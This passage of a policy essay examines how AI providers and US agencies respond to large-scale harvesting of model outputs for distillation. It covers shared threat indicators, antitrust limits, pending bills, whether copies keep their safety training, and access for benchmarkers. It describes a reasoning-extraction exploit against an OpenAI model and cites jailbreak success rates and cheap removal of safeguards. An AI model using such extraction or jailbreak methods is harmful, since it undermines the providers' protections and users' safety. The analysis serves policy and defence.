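| Sharing | Authorities and industry partners | Other providers, Frontier Model Forum | Belongs to the Forum |

Anthropic published domain names and an internet address used by a network of fake dating apps, so other companies could check their own records for them. It published nothing similar for the harvesting campaigns. Many of the harvesters' addresses probably belong to resellers with unrelated customers, and publishing a list could show harvesters how Anthropic detected them. But without a list, providers that are not Anthropic's partners can't search their own traffic for those addresses.

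Anthropic works out which company is behind a group of accounts before banning them all, because a company that loses only some of its accounts can switch to the others. Alibaba did this quickly after Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts. While Anthropic waits, however, the harvester keeps collecting outputs. Anthropic can also require people to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who don't.

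OpenAI handled its September case much as it would a software flaw. The operators had copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and got the model to write it out there in plain text. Johnson reports that OpenAI banned the accounts, fixed the bug and told the Frontier Model Forum, because other companies' models had the same weakness. OpenAI filed its account of the incident under *Security* on its news pages. In November it argued that distillation was also a safety issue.

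OpenAI also tests its defences as a security team would test a network. According to 新智元, it had six AI models attack those defences. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that attempts to extract reasoning from the request in progress succeeded 0.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, down from 22.9% with GPT-6 Astra.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has explained how much evidence its staff need before they attribute a campaign to a company. This matters more for harvesting than for most threats, since the accused company is usually a direct competitor.

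### Sharing between competitors

Harvesters often use several providers, so each sees only part of a campaign. Anthropic says that before Zhipu released its model GLM 5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software vulnerabilities into hacking challenges. They had another American developer's model solve the challenges and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. From its own records, Anthropic would have seen something very like a cybersecurity benchmark with Claude as the grader, while the other developer would have seen someone using its model to solve hacking challenges.

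Providers share what security teams call indicators of compromise. In an ordinary break-in, these might be the address of an attacker's server or the name of a malicious file. For harvesting, they could be internet addresses, payment details or a piece of text repeated in every prompt. webindia123 reports that OpenAI gives such indicators to other model providers. Information from partners also helped Anthropic make some of its February attributions.

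The NSA, CISA and FBI want cloud platforms and services that combine many developers' models to join in. Their advisory has also gone out through the usual channels for security warnings. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) passed it on to water utilities, although few of them are likely to have a frontier model to protect.

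Antitrust law limits this cooperation. The Slop's *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft* cites people familiar with the discussions who say AI companies are unsure what they may share under existing antitrust guidance and would like the government to clarify it. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that exchanging technical details of cyber threats was unlikely to violate antitrust law, because such details reveal little about prices or business plans.

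Congress went further in 2015, when it exempted companies from antitrust claims for exchanging indicators of cybersecurity threats. The exemption was temporary and depends on renewal. It covers information about actions that threaten the security of a computer system or its data, and expressly excludes actions that only breach consumer terms of service. Harvesting with stolen API keys probably qualifies as such a threat. It is much less clear that the exemption covers information about a competitor that buys answers through an account in its own name and trains on them.

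Agreeing to refuse a customer is legally riskier than exchanging technical details. OpenAI can probably tell Anthropic safely that an address belongs to a harvester, as long as Anthropic decides for itself what to do. But if the two companies agree not to serve a certain startup, the startup could accuse them of a boycott. A binding agreement would, however, remove the providers' financial reason to keep selling to harvesters.

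Sharing can also spread mistakes. Suppose three providers each wrongly flag 40% of honest benchmarkers, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each acts only on its own flags, about 6% of benchmarkers lose access to all three ($0.4^3$). If all three ban anyone whom any of them has flagged, the share is

$$1-(1-0.4)^3 \approx 78\%$$

Providers can avoid most of this damage by treating another company's flag as a reason to investigate an account, without closing it automatically.

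### Washington's measures so far

The White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 made harvesting a matter of federal policy. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the government would share information about foreign campaigns with American AI companies and help them coordinate. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the administration was also exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum announced no penalties. Uren called it "a little governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would frighten Chinese developers.

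According to Axios, Kratsios also argued that abilities gained by distillation may not last, because detection will improve and companies that depend on copying will fall behind. He may be right about their next models, but a company keeps the model it has already trained, and anyone who has downloaded the weights keeps them too.

Most of what followed has been advice or proposals.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Status in early December |
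|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum | 23 April | Promises cooperation, sets no penalties |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Still before Congress in mid-November | No sign that it has become law |
| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | 8 September | Published, with voluntary recommendations |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Made public 22 October | No sign that it has become law |
| Entity List sanctions for distillation | Under discussion since the summer | None by mid-October, and none reported since |
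| House committees' joint report | 20 November | Recommendations only |

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had no comprehensive policy on distillation and had not added any company to the list over it. A month later, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* to use the list and pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

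Zhipu's case suggests that a listing would not end harvesting. The company has been on the Entity List since January 2025 over alleged links to China's military, yet Anthropic attributes millions of exchanges to it in the summer of 2026. A listing can make chips harder to buy, but it does little to stop someone from opening an API account under a false name.

The AI Cyber Defense Act would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the sharing that has helped open models develop. So three federal agencies had accused six companies of malicious distillation before the government had formally defined it. A good definition would help benchmarkers, particularly if it named evaluation as a legitimate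 use.

The bill's two main sponsors give different reasons for supporting it. Pat Harrigan, a Republican, emphasises money. He thinks China is choosing to stay six to 12 months behind and copy for 5 to 10% of the cost, so that it can spend heavily once American companies falter. George Whitesides, a Democrat, says every month gained can be used to build safeguards. Only his argument is about safety, and it depends on American developers using the extra time that way.

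Congress is also interested in where copied abilities end up. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported on American companies' use of Chinese models. They recommended that companies and agencies share threat information and that the government penalize illicit extraction. 新智元 reports that OpenAI has also asked Congress for legislation and stronger export controls.

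### Whether copies lose their safeguards

The main safety argument for treating harvesting as a core threat is that it copies a model's dangerous abilities without the safeguards around them. In its February brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned that models distilled for coding keep strong skills but learn "little, if any" of the original's safety training, though it gave no measurements. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can contribute to dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. OpenAI's experiment on reasoning traces supports this for cybersecurity, since a student model trained on defensive work improved at attacking software.

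Anthropic's best example is Zhipu's failed attempt to collect cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, in which safeguards against misuse also protected against harvesting. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, NIST later identified a Zhipu model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. The committees also report that an American developer found Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release.

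These findings make the danger plausible, but they don't show how much of it came from harvesting. Zhipu also had public vulnerability data, its own researchers and its own training methods. Estimating the contribution of harvested outputs would require comparing the model with a version trained without them, which only Zhipu could make.

The claim about lost safeguards combines two kinds of protection. The first is outside the model, such as classifiers that block requests and staff who close accounts. A harvester can't copy these from the model's answers, but any company can build its own. The second is the model's trained habit of refusing, which can transfer. When Gudibande and colleagues trained imitation models on ChatGPT's conversations in 2023, the models became less likely to produce toxic text because they had copied ChatGPT's caution along with its style. A harvester seeking hacking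 skills would presumably discard refusals, though, since they don't show the student model how to solve the task.

Independent tests have found that some of the accused companies' models are weak at refusing harmful requests. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. Earlier that year, the networking company Cisco attacked the original R1 with 50 harmful prompts, and all of them succeeded.

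But Cisco's attacks also succeeded 96% of the time on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 86% of the time on GPT-4o. A developer can produce a model that is easy to jailbreak without harvesting from a rival. The likelier explanation for R1's result is that DeepSeek put less work into safety training, which it could have done with or without OpenAI's outputs.

Publishing the weights probably matters more than how the developer trained the model. The House committees say anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing. That would also be true of many American open-weight models, including carefully trained ones. Even if Zhipu's model had reproduced Claude's refusals perfectly, a criminal could still have removed them.

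Hosted models can also be misused. The committees cite breaches at several South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Anthropic describes extortionists and suspected Russian spies who used Claude for similar work. Anthropic could close their accounts and learn from what they had done, but no one can do this with someone who runs a downloaded model.

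The safety argument is therefore strongest when it is about timing. If harvesting brings a dangerous open-weight model forward by three months, defenders have three fewer months to fix the weaknesses it can exploit. This applies to large campaigns aimed at hazardous skills, such as the one Anthropic attributes to Zhipu, but hardly to a company that copies how Claude summarises emails.

### A commercial dispute in security language

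Critics see the security case as a way for American companies to protect their business. The companies have given them some reason to think so. Google's first complaint was about intellectual property, and Harrigan's is mainly about the cost of staying ahead. In July, Anthropic pointed to harvesting when it called for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Such controls would also weaken its competitors.

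The proposed rules also depend on who does the copying. The AI Cyber Defense Act targets organisations based in or controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, though NIST's director could add others. It would not normally apply to xAI, whose founder admitted in court that the company had partly distilled OpenAI's models. If copying is dangerous because safeguards get lost, an American copier should worry legislators too. Legislators could reply that American courts and regulators can reach xAI but have little power over Moonshot.

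ASIS International quotes a commentator, Qian, who says that beliefs about copying, "whether fully substantiated or not", lead Washington to see technology competition with China more as a matter of security than of innovation. Accusations against Chinese companies may therefore get less scrutiny than they deserve, as the mistaken dates in the agencies' advisory suggest.

Many people find it hard to sympathise with AI developers who complain of copying. When The Decoder reported that Google and OpenAI had complained of data theft, it added "yes, you read that right". Authors, artists and news organisations are suing American developers for training on their work without permission or payment. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a case over pirated books.

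Those lawsuits weaken the developers' moral case but don't undermine the security argument. A model that helps people hack hospitals is just as dangerous if the company it was copied from used pirated books. The hypocrisy charge is much stronger against the intellectual property complaint, because developers want more protection for their outputs than they have given other people's writing.

The best reply to the charge of commercial self-interest is that harvesting can harm people outside both companies. The resellers use cards and API keys stolen from others, and Anthropic says that some of the customer conversations DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed into Claude exposed the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. If that is accurate, harvesting has harmed ordinary users' confidentiality in a way Google did not anticipate in its February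 report. Investigating stolen keys and exposed data is ordinary security work, whatever one thinks of distillation.

Treating harvesting as a security threat may also close markets and restrict research. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's February memo to Congress named university research labs as well as Chinese companies among those using its models in ways that would help build competitors. A university group that trains a small model on GPT's answers may breach OpenAI's terms, but it has little in common with a reseller running 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

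Both the United States and China could restrict access to AI models. Martindale reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States constrains Chinese models, and the House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced ones. American companies that rely on those models would then lose a cheap supply. Supporters of a tougher policy argue that this dependence is itself a risk and that companies should find alternatives early. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote that Kimi K3's release had squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. That pace makes it hard to distinguish carefully between fraud, competition and research.

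### Keeping benchmarking open

The agencies advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large company. A researcher who opens an account on the day a model is released and runs 2,000 benchmark requests could match all three. Providers therefore need a way to recognise legitimate testers even when their traffic looks abnormal.

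Registered evaluator accounts would be the most direct solution. A tester would tell the provider who it is, roughly how many requests it will send and for how long. In return, the provider would promise not to ban the account or alter the answers it receives without notice. Anthropic says something similar about biology: that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work, and that providers should offer the most hazardous abilities through programmes for trusted users. The same reasoning applies to benchmarking, where the purpose of a request is just as hard to identify.

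Parts of such a scheme exist. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given outside researchers free API credits, mainly for safety work, and in 2025 they relaxed some safeguards for each other's testers. These grants and private arrangements gave no general right to benchmark. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" that would protect good-faith safety researchers from lawsuits and account bans. The main providers have not adopted it as a common standard, and because it was written for safety research, it might not cover a competitor comparing coding scores.

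Registration could also let a provider give evaluators a better model than customers get, because the provider would know which accounts are theirs. An evaluator can guard against this by sending a small random sample of the same tasks from an ordinary account, if the scheme expressly permits such checks.

Rules on transcripts could address cases where a company benchmarks honestly and later trains on the results. Testers might agree to keep transcripts for a year, store them away from their training data, and record who opens them. A year would leave time to correct a grader's mistakes. None of the main providers' public terms contains such a rule. A provider couldn't monitor a competitor's storage, but if it found that transcripts had been used in training, it would have a clear promise to enforce and wouldn't need to argue about the competitor's original intent.

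A developer could compare models without collecting their answers by sending its tasks to an independent tester, which would run them on several companies' models and return only the scores. Government institutes in the United States and Britain already test some models before release by agreement with the developers, and private firms publish rankings. This works well for comparing products but is less useful to engineers who need to read the answers to understand why their model fails. Developers may also not want to hand over private test questions.

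Audits of training data would address the training itself, which is what providers object to. The European Union's AI Act provides a limited form of this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers use the official template to report whether they used synthetic data from other models, including through distillation, and which models produced it. But no outside auditor has to compare their answers with the data.

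In a full audit, a provider could give a neutral auditor copies of the answers it sent to suspicious accounts, and the auditor could search the accused company's dataset for them. A computer can find exact copies quickly, but if the company has rewritten the answers, someone may have to inspect a sample. If a fine-tuning set of one million examples contained 2,000 benchmark transcripts, a random sample of 1,000 examples would include at least one transcript about 86% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise it, and the company could show the auditor a different dataset from the one it used.

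An audit could also, in principle, clear Moonshot or DeepSeek of accusations that outsiders can't currently check. But they would be very unlikely to accept an American auditor, and American developers facing copyright suits have their own reasons to keep training data private. A deal among American companies is more realistic, and it could start with the rivals that already test each other's models.
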